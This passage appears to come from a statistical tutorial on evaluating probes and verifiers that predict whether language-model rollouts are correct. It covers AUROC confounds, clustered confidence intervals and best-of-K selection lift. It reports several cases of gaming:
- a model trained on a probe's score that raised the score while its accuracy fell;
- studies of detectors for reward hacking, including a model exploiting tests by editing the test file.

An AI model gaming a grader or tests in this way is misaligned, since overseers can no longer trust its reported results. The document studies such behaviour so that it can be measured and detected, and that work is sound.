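The 0.927 is more direct evidence. A score that reflected only difficulty would average 0.5, so the probe does tend to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same puzzle. This is consistent with the near-chance results for MATH and for agents, because those probes made their predictions early in an attempt. The Countdown probe reads the hidden state after the reasoning has ended, when the model may already have written out an equation that reaches the target, and recognising a finished solution is easier than predicting one.

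For this reason, the 0.927 doesn't show that the model can predict its own success or that the hidden state contains more information than the text. On Kirin's logic questions, a classifier that used only words did about as well as the probe. For Countdown, a short program that searches the reasoning for a valid equation might also do well, but the students don't report this comparison.

Another of their experiments suggests that the probe partly relies on writing style. They trained the model for 100 more steps with the probe score as its only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The model had learned to write in ways that raised the score without solving the puzzle. An AUROC measures how well a score ranks rollouts like those in the test, and the score can rank poorly once training changes the rollouts the model produces.

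The pooled AUROC of 0.562 at neutral tokens supports only the narrower claim that the signal at the end of the reasoning is not present throughout. If every hidden state in the reasoning carried a clear trace of the problem's difficulty, the probe would score much higher at random positions. But difficulty could still be readable at the end of the prompt or the end of the reasoning, and not at random points between them. Bulut's MATH results had a similar pattern. The probe's pooled AUROC was only about 0.55 by token 32, even though the problems differed so much in difficulty that the pass rate of other attempts reached an AUROC of 0.981. The neutral-token figure therefore doesn't show how much the problem alone predicts.

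### Two ways to control for difficulty

Within-problem evaluation removes the effect of problem difficulty, but it requires several rollouts per problem and covers only problems with both correct and incorrect rollouts. The alternative is a question-only baseline, which works with one rollout per problem. The analyst predicts correctness from information available before the model starts to answer, then measures how much adding the score improves the AUROC.

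The result depends on the strength of the baseline. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written a single token. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answering without random sampling, the average AUROC over three maths benchmarks was:

- 0.84 for the probe
- 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the question
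- 0.61 for the length of the question

Suppose a score based on the model's reasoning also had an AUROC of 0.84 on these questions. It would seem to offer a gain of 0.23 over question length, but it would offer none over the probe on the prompt. An analyst with access to hidden states should therefore use such a probe as the baseline. In the pre-registered test of early signals, Bulut used human difficulty ratings, topics and text statistics as the baseline, and acknowledges that a probe before generation would have been stronger.

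When earlier attempts are available, their outcomes can serve as the baseline. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this for 6,727 agent runs. The outcomes of other attempts by the same model at the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Features of the complete current run gave 0.726, and combining the two gave 0.923, an increase of 0.029 over the other attempts' outcomes alone.

A small gain over a strong baseline doesn't rule out a good within-problem signal. If most problems are very easy or very hard, the baseline will already rank most pairs of attempts correctly, and even an excellent method for judging individual attempts can improve only the remaining pairs. An evaluator who wants to choose among attempts at the same problem should therefore measure the within-problem AUROC directly.

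### When difficulty is the useful signal

Knowing which problems a model will fail is useful even without knowing which attempts will fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route each question to a suitable model from a pool that varied in cost. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the best single model while cutting costs by up to 70%. Routing depends on comparisons between questions, so a pooled AUROC is a suitable measure for it. Bulut accepts this use of difficulty signals and objects only to presenting them as information about an attempt.

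Difficulty signals also have limits for routing. When Lugoloobi and colleagues increased GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, as the remaining failures became harder to predict from the prompt.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two kinds of information by replaying recorded agent runs under a fixed token budget. One policy chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, using another model's results as a starting point. With 2 million tokens, it solved 162 of 500 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. In a separate test with 250 tasks and a different model, a policy that stopped runs flagged by a monitor as likely to fail solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by difficulty, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor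 to the difficulty-based policy didn't help.

They estimate that stopping runs early would have started to help in this test at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, whereas the early monitors had 0.50 to 0.55. The advantage of choosing tasks by difficulty is probably somewhat overstated, because the policy used each task's average cost from the complete records, which nobody would have for a new task. This doesn't explain why the monitor failed to help, since the policies with and without the monitor used the same costs.

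### Rankings that change with the mix of tasks

The pooled AUROC can also change when only the mix of problems changes. If a Countdown test contained only four-integer puzzles, their difficulty would probably vary less. The pooled AUROC would then tend to be lower, even if the probe distinguished attempts at each puzzle just as well as before.

Pooling can reverse the ranking of two scores. Suppose a benchmark combines two tasks, and half the rollouts on each are correct. Score A gives incorrect and correct rollouts 0.1 and 0.2 on the first task, and 0.8 and 0.9 on the second. Within each task, it ranks every correct rollout above every incorrect one, but correct rollouts on the first task score below incorrect ones on the second. Score B uses the same scale for both tasks and ranks the correct rollout above the incorrect one in 80% of pairs, whichever tasks the rollouts come from.

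| Share of rollouts from the first task | Pooled AUROC of A | Pooled AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Score A has a higher AUROC than score B on each task separately, but B has the higher AUROC on the pooled benchmark when each task makes up at least about 28% of it. This is a small version of an example in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026). The paper proves that checking each task separately, or even every mix of two tasks, can't guarantee that a ranking holds for mixes of three or more.

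They then looked for reversals in 11,019 answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four benchmarks. The data include 35 methods for estimating the model's uncertainty, which make 595 pairs. On the half of the data reserved for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four benchmarks in 239 pairs. For 66 of these, some mix of the benchmarks reversed the order. In one case, a method led by at least 1.4 percentage points of AUROC on each benchmark and by 8 points when the four had equal weight, but trailed by 8 points under another mix.

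Some of these mixes may be too extreme to matter. The results also depend on how the answers were marked. Of the 62 reversals that Movahhedrad and colleagues found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three marking methods. Reversals were rare in a test with an image classifier. When they grouped 15 types of image corruption into four families, all 15 comparisons with a consistent winner kept that winner under every mix.

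Converting each method's scores to ranks within each benchmark removed all 66 reversals, because the scores then had a similar distribution on every benchmark. In the example above, this would put A's scores for the two tasks on the same scale. But ranking also removes information about which benchmarks are harder, which a routing system would need.

Even with the same mix, pooling and averaging can rank detectors differently. *RH-Detect*, by Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), tests how well language models detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test or grader without doing the intended task. On data from six sources, Qwen 3.5 Flash had a higher pooled AUROC than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 0.962 to 0.960, but Gemini was ahead by 0.951 to 0.943 when each source had equal weight. These gaps are small and may be due to chance. Both models had a higher AUROC with pooling than with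 averaging, but GPT-5 Nano had a lower one, 0.817 pooled against an average of 0.857 per source. This would be expected if its scores were higher on some sources than on others regardless of whether the model it was judging had cheated.

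## Putting a confidence interval on an AUROC when each problem has several rollouts

The pooled AUROC of 0.980 for the Countdown probe averages about 10.4 million comparisons among 6,496 rollouts, but its precision depends mainly on the number of problems, which is 406. The standard formulas treat all the rollouts as independent, which usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### The Hanley-McNeil formula

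Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a standard error that needs only the AUROC, A, and the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts, C and F:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (C − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (F − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (C × F)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct rollouts both score higher than the same incorrect one, and Q₂ is the chance that one correct rollout scores higher than two incorrect ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The formulas are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions and are usually close for other distributions.

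If all C × F comparisons were independent, we would need only the first term, A(1 − A). The other two terms account for comparisons that share a rollout. For the 109 CT images in the first section, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.006, while the full formula gives 0.033. The 95% interval for the area of 0.893 is therefore 0.829 to 0.957.

The formula treats rollouts that share a problem as separate draws, as if the 109 images came from 109 different patients.

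### DeLong's method and Obuchowski's extension

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, estimate the standard error from the scores without assuming a distribution. For each rollout, the analyst finds the share of its comparisons in which the correct rollout scores higher, counting ties as half. Here are the shares for the six invented rollouts from the first section, whose AUROC was 0.83.

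| Rollout | Outcome | Share of comparisons ranked correctly | Share minus AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | correct | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| A2 | correct | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| B1 | correct | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| B2 | incorrect | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| C1 | incorrect | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| C2 | incorrect | 1.00 | 0.17 |

DeLong's variance is the variance of the correct rollouts' shares divided by C, plus the variance of the incorrect rollouts' shares divided by F. Here that is 0.028/3 + 0.083/3 = 0.037, for a standard error of 0.19. The curves in the paper's title are "correlated" because they come from two scores for the same cases. The method accounts for that correlation but still requires the cases to be independent.

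Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they examine several locations in each patient's scan. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data*, point out that the usual inference for the AUROC is invalid for such data. Their variance formula has one part for patients with the disease and another for patients without it. This split doesn't fit rollouts, because one problem can have both correct and incorrect ones.

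Obuchowski (1997), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data*, extends DeLong's method to clusters that can contain both classes. Apart from small-sample corrections, the calculation is:

1. For each problem, add up the last column of the table for its correct rollouts and divide by C.
2. Do the same for its incorrect rollouts and divide by F.
3. Add the two results to get one number per problem.
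4. Square these numbers, add them up, multiply by n/(n − 1) for n problems and take the square root.

The three problems have totals of 0.056, −0.167 and 0.111, which give a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.19. Obuchowski's own corrections raise it to 0.28 in this tiny example but make little difference with hundreds of problems.

Problem B contributes most because its incorrect rollout scores higher than its correct one, which makes both deviations negative. When the score mostly reflects difficulty, the deviations on a mixed-outcome problem tend to have opposite signs. If all of a problem's scores are high, its correct rollouts outrank more incorrect rollouts than usual, but its incorrect rollouts also outrank more correct ones. These effects partly cancel, so the design effect for accuracy is a poor guide to the design effect for an AUROC.

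### Many samples of 64 questions

The number of problems matters even with many samples. Bulut's leave-one-out pass rate, which does well because it reflects each problem's difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.917 on 16,384 samples, but these came from only 64 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Resampling whole questions gave an interval of 0.875 to 0.938.

The Hanley-McNeil formula also needs the share of correct samples, which Bulut doesn't report. If half were correct, C and F would both be 8,192.

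| Method | Observations | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley-McNeil, all samples | 16,384 | 0.913 to 0.921 | 0.009 |
| Bootstrap over whole questions | 64 questions | 0.875 to 0.938 | 0.063 |
| Hanley-McNeil, one sample per question | 64 | 0.845 to 0.989 | 0.144 |

The interval from resampling questions is about seven times as wide as the one that treats every sample as independent, so the 16,384 samples give about as much precision as 330 independent ones, or five per question. The assumed class balance has little effect on this ratio. The Hanley-McNeil width would be 0.011 if 30% of the samples were correct and 0.008 if 70% were. Taking another 256 samples per question would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 64 questions.

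In Bulut's larger dataset, which has 192,315 solutions to 91,573 maths problems, the AUROC was 0.873, with an interval of 0.870 to 0.876. This interval is about ten times narrower than the GPQA one. The dataset has about 12 times as many rollouts, which would make the interval only about 3.4 times narrower if rollouts were independent. The rest of the narrowing comes from having 1,400 times as many problems. The interval would be about 37 times narrower (√1,400) if only the number of problems mattered, but most of these problems have only two solutions.

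### The bootstrap for an AUROC

The problem-clustered bootstrap used earlier to compare two models also works for an AUROC, pooled or within-problem, and doesn't require a variance formula. The analyst draws whole problems with all their rollouts, recalculates the AUROC each time and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of at least 2,000 results. Two details are specific to AUROC:

- For a within-problem AUROC, two copies of the same problem in a resample count as separate problems.
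- If a resample has no correct rollouts or no incorrect ones, the AUROC is undefined. The analyst should discard it, draw another and keep count of how often this happens.

A resample with only one class contains no evidence about the ranking, so assigning it an AUROC of 0.5 would be wrong. Discarding a few such resamples does little harm, but having to discard many means that one of the outcomes occurs on very few problems. If only 3 of 40 problems have any failures, about 4% of resamples will contain no failures, since (37/40)⁴⁰ = 0.044. The remaining resamples are also unreliable because all their failures come from the same three problems.

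An analyst should therefore count the problems that contain the rarer outcome as well as the rollouts. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of reward hacking on coding attempts by the model Qwen3-8B. In the setting where the model could edit the test file, 333 attempts successfully exploited the tests. These came from only 20 problems, three of which accounted for 80% of them. One detector's average per-problem AUROC was 0.791, with an interval of 0.665 to 0.911.

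Percentile intervals can be asymmetric. This suits an AUROC close to 1, where a symmetric interval can extend past 1, the maximum possible value. The GPQA interval extends 0.042 below the estimate and 0.021 above it.

The limits are also somewhat random, because with 2,000 resamples only 50 lie beyond each limit. When Jiang and colleagues ran two independent sets of 2,000, some limits differed in the third decimal place. If a conclusion depends on that decimal place, the analyst needs more resamples.

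### Keeping two scores paired

To compare two scores, the analyst should calculate both AUROCs on each resample and subtract one from the other. The percentiles of these differences give the interval for the difference in AUROC. Checking whether the two scores' individual intervals overlap would ignore the pairing.

Two of Jiang and colleagues' detectors show how much this matters. One reads the model's hidden states as it writes code. The other first asks the model whether it responded truthfully, then reads the hidden states. Their average per-problem AUROCs were:

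- 0.987 for the first, with an interval of 0.981 to 0.991
- 0.990 for the second, with an interval of 0.985 to 0.994

These intervals overlap for most of their length, but the paired difference is −0.004, with an interval of −0.006 to −0.001. If the two results were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.010 to 0.003 and include zero. The paired interval is narrower because both detectors tend to do poorly on the same problems.

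Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used a more elaborate paired bootstrap. They had two models write up to ten programs per problem and then judge whether each program was correct. They trained several predictors to estimate whether the judgement was right, training each on programs in one language and testing it on another. The languages were Python, C++ and Java.

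For each of 2,000 resamples, they drew whole problems and evaluated every predictor on the same programs. They also used the same draws for all six combinations of training and test language, because the three languages share the same problems. They repeated the experiment with three divisions of the problems into training and test sets, and added the variation between these divisions to the standard error. An ordinary bootstrap leaves out this variation because it treats the trained predictor as fixed.

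For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the best new predictor was a probe on a small part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict. It beat the best conventional predictor by 0.042 ± 0.021 AUROC. A related method had about the same average lead, but its results varied more between divisions of the data, so its margin of error was ±0.043 and its interval just reached zero. This difference in reliability might not have appeared in an analysis of a single trained version.

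All the trained predictors had within-problem AUROCs between 0.616 and 0.618, so Campos and colleagues attribute the probe's lead mainly to recognising problems on which the model judges poorly. The confidence interval for the lead would not have shown this.

Rollouts also share a problem when several models each answer it once. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether other models' answers were correct. They tested it on 1,953 responses, with several models answering the same questions, and used DeLong's test to compare it with other methods. Its AUROC was 0.863, with a bootstrap interval of 0.847 to 0.879. That interval is 0.032 wide, about the same as the 0.033 that the Hanley-McNeil formula would give for 1,953 independent responses if about half were correct.

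That matters little for the main comparison. The best competing method that needs only one response had an AUROC of 0.649. Even if seven models' answers to a question carried no more information than one answer, the gap of 0.214 would be more than five standard errors. Testing a gap of 0.02 would require resampling whole questions.

### Why a null result may leave a real effect possible

Bulut's pre-registered test used 33 attempts by two models on 17 held-out problems. Adding early signals to a prediction based only on the question raised AUROC by 0.026, with a paired interval of −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut had decided in advance to count the signals as useful only if this interval excluded zero, so they did not pass the test.

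The interval includes both zero and a gain of 0.15, so this result is not evidence that the signals contain nothing useful. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.056, so a test of this size would miss a true gain of 0.10 more than half the time.

The baseline also left no room for improvement on one of the two models, Gemma-4, because it already ranked all 16 of that model's attempts perfectly. For the other model, Ministral-3, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but this is from only 17 attempts, and Bulut makes no claim about either model separately.

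For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding the early signals lowered the AUROC by 0.090. The confidence interval for the change was −0.213 to 0.033, which includes zero, so this result doesn't establish that the signals make predictions worse.

To show that an effect is negligible, an evaluator must first choose the smallest gain that would matter. If that gain is 0.02, the whole confidence interval must lie between −0.02 and 0.02. Bulut set no such margin and described the result as a failure to detect a gain, not as proof that there is none.

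The within-problem result for the four-token probe on MATH is stronger evidence of a small effect. The upper limit of its confidence interval is 0.527, which rules out a large average signal when problems are weighted by their failures, but a few problems could still have a strong signal.

### Small gaps and wrong labels

A bootstrap interval does not account for errors in the labels. This can be a serious omission when two detectors both have AUROCs above 0.99 and differ by only a few thousandths.

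Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether attempts took a shortcut, but assigned some negative labels by rule. If an attempt failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged, they usually labelled it honest without using the judge. In a random sample of 901 such attempts, the judge found five shortcuts (0.55%), and the upper end of the interval for this rate was 1.29%.

The test data contained 7,705 of these unjudged negatives. To see how much the errors could matter, Jiang and colleagues changed a random 0.55% of these labels (about 42) to positive and recalculated the differences between detectors, repeating this 100 times. The paired differences moved by up to 0.006. When they changed 1.29% (about 99 labels), the differences moved by up to 0.010.

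So few labels can matter because the average weights every mixed-outcome problem equally. If a problem has one known shortcut, a second positive label determines half of its AUROC. If it has none, changing one label adds the problem to the average, with an AUROC that depends entirely on that attempt.

The best detector without an extra pass through the language model had an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.993 for a self-report probe. The paired difference was 0.004, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.008. It is statistically significant if the labels are correct, but it is smaller than 0.006, the largest shift from the simulated label errors. That shift is the maximum across several comparisons, so label errors may change this difference by less. Still, the ranking of detectors this close is uncertain, and more resamples or more rollouts labelled the same way would not settle it.

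### Keeping one rollout per problem

With one rollout per problem, no two observations share a problem. If the problems are independent, the Hanley-McNeil and DeLong formulas are valid without correction. An analyst can also bootstrap individual rollouts, since resampling rollouts is then the same as resampling problems.

For Countdown, this would leave 406 rollouts, about 223 of them correct. At an AUROC of 0.980, the Hanley-McNeil margin of error is ±0.013. Treating all 6,496 rollouts as independent gives ±0.003. The correct margin for the full data should normally lie between the two. The wider interval, 0.967 to 0.993, is still above the 0.94 or 0.95 estimated earlier for the best score based only on difficulty, although that estimate is uncertain.

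The loss of precision is greater when one outcome is rare. Suppose a model solves 95% of 400 problems and a score has an AUROC of 0.80. One rollout per problem gives about 20 failures, and the margin of error is ±0.077. With 200 successes and 200 failures, it would be ±0.043. Sixteen rollouts per problem would give about 320 failures. If every problem had the same 5% failure rate, the failures would come from more than half of the problems, so an analysis clustered by problem would have much more information about failures than one using a single rollout per problem.

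Since a within-problem AUROC also requires repeated rollouts, an evaluator who already has them should keep them all and resample whole problems. The single-rollout analysis is still a useful check, because its AUROC should agree with the all-rollout AUROC within sampling error when every problem has the same number of rollouts.

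## Measuring the lift from selecting among rollouts

The accuracy a system would gain by using a score to pick its answers depends on how often a problem's rollouts differ in outcome, as well as on the score's AUROC. The reported gain also depends on the baseline. An evaluator therefore can't work out the gain from the AUROC alone, even when the interval around it is narrow.

### Best-of-K selection, its baseline and its ceiling

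In best-of-K selection, a system samples K rollouts for a problem, scores each one and submits the highest-scoring one. The natural baseline is to submit one of the K at random, which has an expected accuracy of pass@1. The ceiling is pass@K, the share of problems with at least one correct rollout, because no selector can submit a correct answer the model never wrote. If each rollout is correct with probability p, the ceiling for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

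With two rollouts, the lift follows from three cases:

1. Both rollouts are correct, with probability p². Any choice is right.
2. Both are incorrect, with probability (1 − p)². Any choice is wrong.
3. One is correct and the other is not, with probability 2p(1 − p). The selector is right if the correct rollout has the higher score. The probability of this is the problem's own AUROC, A.

The accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)A. Subtracting the baseline p leaves 2p(1 − p)(A − ½). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same gain for a single question. Averaging over problems gives:

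lift = 2v(A − ½)

Here v is the mean of p(1 − p) over problems, the within-problem variance from the comparison of two models. A is now the within-problem AUROC with every outcome pair weighted equally. A perfect score has A = 1 and a lift of v, the most any selector can gain from two rollouts.

For the Countdown model, v = 0.12 and A = 0.93 give a lift of about 10 points, against a ceiling of 12. Both inputs are approximate. The students' AUROC of 0.927 gives equal weight to each problem rather than each pair, and their count of matched pairs suggests that v is closer to 0.09. The lift would then be about 8 points and the ceiling 9.

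The formula doesn't include the pooled AUROC. On the earlier benchmark, where half the problems have a success probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, a score that reflects only difficulty has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a lift of zero. On a benchmark where every problem has a success probability of 0.5, a score that behaves the same way on each problem could also have a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but its lift would be 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 20 points.

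In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this gap in a version of GPT-2 that reasons in hidden states instead of text. They added random noise to those states to produce up to 16 continuations for each maths problem. Their scores had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.86 across problems, but a correlation of only about 0.1 with the success chances of different continuations of the same problem. At least one of 16 continuations was correct on 53.3% of problems, while the model without noise solved 42.3%, so a selector could have gained up to about 11 points. The best of 90 configurations changed accuracy by −0.9 points, with an interval of −4.7 to 2.9.

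Taking the best of 90 configurations would normally exaggerate a gain, so the lack of one is more convincing. But the baseline was the run without noise, which is hard to beat because noise slightly lowers the model's accuracy. A selector could do better than a random choice among the noisy continuations and still lose to that baseline.

### More than two rollouts

For larger K, the AUROC no longer determines the lift, even on a single problem. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy depends on p and the whole ROC curve. Take a cut-off that a share F of the problem's incorrect rollouts exceed, and let T be the share of correct rollouts that exceed it. The accuracy of best-of-K is then:

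1 − K(1 − p) ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T)]^(K−1) dF

The expression after the minus sign is the chance that an incorrect rollout wins. Any of the K rollouts could be that winner, and each is incorrect with probability 1 − p. The bracket is the chance that one other rollout scores lower than the winner, and all K − 1 others must score lower. Setting K to 2 gives the earlier formula, and setting T to 1 everywhere, which corresponds to a perfect score, gives pass@K.

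As K grows, only the highest scores matter. Suppose that correct rollouts are four times as likely as incorrect ones to score above any very high cut-off. On a problem with p = 0.5, best-of-K accuracy then approaches 80%, while the ceiling approaches 100%. The limit depends on how often incorrect rollouts get the very highest scores compared with correct ones, and these few incorrect rollouts have little effect on an AUROC.

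Results for small K therefore can't predict results for large K. On one grade-school maths question, Dorner and colleagues found that several verifiers (models that score answers) gave almost the same accuracy for up to three rollouts and then diverged. They checked the formula by sampling and scoring 1,000 responses to each of a few questions, and its predictions were close to the simulated accuracies.

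The lift doesn't always rise with the ceiling either. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which tests probes on factual questions, doubling the rollouts from 16 to 32 raised the ceiling on the TriviaQA benchmark from 86.0% to 87.9%. But picking the rollout with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy both times.

### Is the Countdown lift larger than chance?

Yeung and Ramaswamy report that best-of-16 selection with the probe solves 67.0% of the 406 problems (about 272), compared with 54.9% (about 223) for the first rollout, a lift of 12.1 percentage points.

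Although the selector uses 6,496 rollouts, it submits one answer per problem, so this is a comparison of 406 model pairs. McNemar's test needs the number of discordant problems. The paper doesn't give it, but the two totals limit how large it can be:

- The first rollout fails on 406 − 223 = 183 problems, so selection can rescue at most 183.
- The selected rollout fails on 406 − 272 = 134 problems, so selection can spoil at most 134 correct first answers.

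In the worst case, 317 problems are discordant, which gives z = (183 − 134)/√317 = 2.75 and a two-sided p-value of 0.006. Fewer discordant problems would give a larger z, because the difference stays at 49. The lift is therefore statistically significant in a test with one observation per problem, unlike the 2.8-point difference between the two training methods.

The worst case can't be close to the truth, since it would mean that the first and selected rollouts never both fail, even on the hardest problems. Every discordant problem has mixed outcomes, so if the "218-244" in the students' limitations counts mixed problems, at most 244 are discordant and z is at least 3.1. With 101 discordant problems (75 rescued and 26 spoiled, for example), z would be 4.9.

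The size of the lift is much less certain than its sign. In the worst case, the 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 20.6 points. With 101 discordant problems, it would run from 7.4 to 16.8 points.

### The first rollout or the mean of all 16

The first rollout has the same expected accuracy as a random choice among the 16, but scoring only the first is noisier than averaging all 16. If 8 of the 16 rollouts on a problem are correct, the average is 0.5, while the first rollout scores either 0 or 1.

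Using the first rollout instead of the mean of all K adds v(1 − 1/K)/n to the variance of the lift. For v = 0.12, K = 16 and n = 406, the square root of this extra variance is 1.7 points. If the students had shuffled each problem's rollouts before taking the first, the reported lift could easily have been 10 or 14 points with the same probe. With 101 discordant problems, using the mean would reduce the standard error of the lift from 2.4 points to 1.7. The mean requires no new samples, only the share of correct rollouts on each problem. Kirin calculates the random-choice baseline this way.

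### Four baselines for one Countdown model

The accuracy of the model trained on the checker's reward differs from one part of the students' paper to another.

| Accuracy | Problems | Rollouts | Answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.9% | 406 | The first on each problem | Probably the first |
| 57.4% | 406 | Only those with two or more answers | The last |
| 58.3% | 500 | All | The first |
| 60.7% | 500 | All | The last |

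Subtracting these baselines from 67.0% would give lifts of 6.3 to 12.1 points. The 54.9% baseline is the right one to use because only it comes from the same part of the same table as the selection result, but its scoring rule is unclear. Yeung and Ramaswamy call it "verifier-scored", and in training the verifier marks the last answer. But elsewhere they report a first-answer accuracy of 55.0% for this model, which suggests that the 54.9% is also for first answers. If they marked the baseline and the selected rollouts by different rules, part of the lift would come from that difference.

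The 57.4% is the baseline for another kind of selection, in which the probe chooses among several answers within one rollout. On the 406 problems, 5,458 rollouts contained at least two answers:

- In 2,983, the first and last answers were both correct.
- In 490, only the first was correct.
- In 150, only the last was correct.
- In 1,835, both were wrong.

The last answer was therefore correct in 3,133 of them, or 57.4%. Choosing an answer with the probe, and using the last one when no score passed the threshold, gave 66.1%. The students report this as a lift of 8.7 points. But the first answer was correct in 3,473 rollouts, or 63.6%, so always taking the first answer would gain 6.2 of those points without a probe. The probe adds the other 2.5 points, and this figure may be slightly too high if the students chose the threshold of 0.35 on these problems.

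### The 83.0% row

The same table lists an "adaptive budget" with an average of four rollouts per problem and an accuracy of 83.0%. According to a note in the row, this "matches K=16 uniform", but selecting from 16 rollouts on every problem gives only 67.0%, which is 16 points lower. In the list of contributions, the benefit of the adaptive budget is only 2.4 points.

The 83.0% is most likely a ceiling, the share of problems with at least one correct rollout when the probe decides how many rollouts each problem receives. The 2.4 points would then be the gain over giving every problem four rollouts. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't define the measure, but this reading fits other figures in the paper. At 83.0%, 337 problems have at least one correct rollout. If 218 to 244 of these are mixed, the model always solves the other 93 to 119. To reach 223 correct answers overall, it would have to solve the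 mixed problems about half the time, which is plausible.

The ceiling is 83%, so a perfect selector could gain about 28 points. The probe gains 12.1 points, or 43% of that. On the mixed problems, the probe would pick a correct rollout 70% to 73% of the time, compared with about half the time for a random choice.

This is lower than a within-problem AUROC of 0.927 would suggest. If the scores of correct and incorrect rollouts followed two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC, the best of 8 correct rollouts would outscore the best of 8 incorrect ones about 99% of the time. Even with 2 correct and 14 incorrect, a correct rollout would have the top score more than 80% of the time. One possible explanation is that a few wrong rollouts receive extremely high scores, which lowers best-of-16 accuracy much more than it lowers the AUROC. Another is the scoring rule, because the probe predicts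 the first answer. If the 67.0% is based on last answers, rollouts that began with a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one may have been selected and counted as incorrect. The students could settle this by publishing the selected rollouts' accuracy under both rules.

### Majority voting as a baseline

Comparison with random choice shows whether a score contains information about which rollout is correct. But anyone with 16 rollouts could also submit the most common answer, which requires no probe. The lift over this majority voting baseline is usually much smaller. In *TrajSelector* (2025), which proposes a small verifier that reads the sampling model's hidden states, random choice among 16 rollouts scored 45.42% and majority voting 53.06%. Any selector's lift there is therefore 7.6 points smaller when measured against majority voting.

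*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared the two approaches with 32 rollouts per question, using a Qwen model and Ministral-3-8B. For the Qwen model:

| Benchmark | Highest probe score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| EntityQ | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% |

The probe is slightly ahead on two benchmarks and behind on the others. Its 77.8% on TriviaQA is the best result among 40 layers, the worst of which scored 74.8%, so the choice of layer could account for the 0.7-point lead.

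In a preprint, Yudin (2026) trained a linear probe on pairs of answers to the same question to score the correct answer higher. On the MATH benchmark, the probe beat majority voting by 2.1 points with two rollouts and by 0.6 ± 1.0 points with four.

A stronger baseline explains at least part of this drop. When two rollouts disagree, each answer has one vote, so majority voting is no better than a random choice. With four rollouts, one answer can get more votes than any other even when some rollouts disagree. The probe could therefore rank rollouts equally well in both settings and still gain less over majority voting with four.

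The evidence for the drop itself is also weak. All three seeds (training runs repeated with different random settings) gave a gain with two rollouts, which would happen one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely. If the ±1.0 is the standard deviation over three seeds, the 95% interval for four rollouts is about −1.9 to 3.1 points, which includes 2.1.

On TriviaQA, the gain with four rollouts was larger. Accuracy rose from 51.3% with majority voting to 56.4% with the probe, which is 58% of the distance to the ceiling. Yudin also reports that the probe picked a correct answer on 91.2% of the questions that had at least one. That percentage includes questions where all four answers were correct, so any choice would have worked, and it should be reported alongside the percentage for random choice.

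Yudin found that a probe trained to classify single answers could have a higher AUROC than the pairwise probe and still be worse at selecting among rollouts. This can happen if recognising easy questions raises the probe's AUROC.

A few easily computed features can also be a strong baseline. Kirin tested selection on 39 questions with mixed outcomes. The probe picked a correct answer on 34 of them, compared with 23.0 expected from random choice, but a selector based on surface features such as length and token probabilities got 35. The probe's lift over random choice is large, but in this test the hidden states added nothing measurable beyond the surface features. The lift was also measured only on mixed questions, and the same 11 extra correct answers would be a smaller share of a full benchmark.

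A Countdown answer can be checked directly by confirming that the equation uses the right numbers and reaches the target. A system that checked all 16 rollouts would therefore reach the ceiling of pass@16 without a probe. The 12.1 points are useful as a measure of the probe, but would have practical value only in tasks that lack such a check. The students write that their gains come at "zero additional inference compute", which is true of reading the hidden states, but sampling 16 rollouts takes more compute than sampling one.

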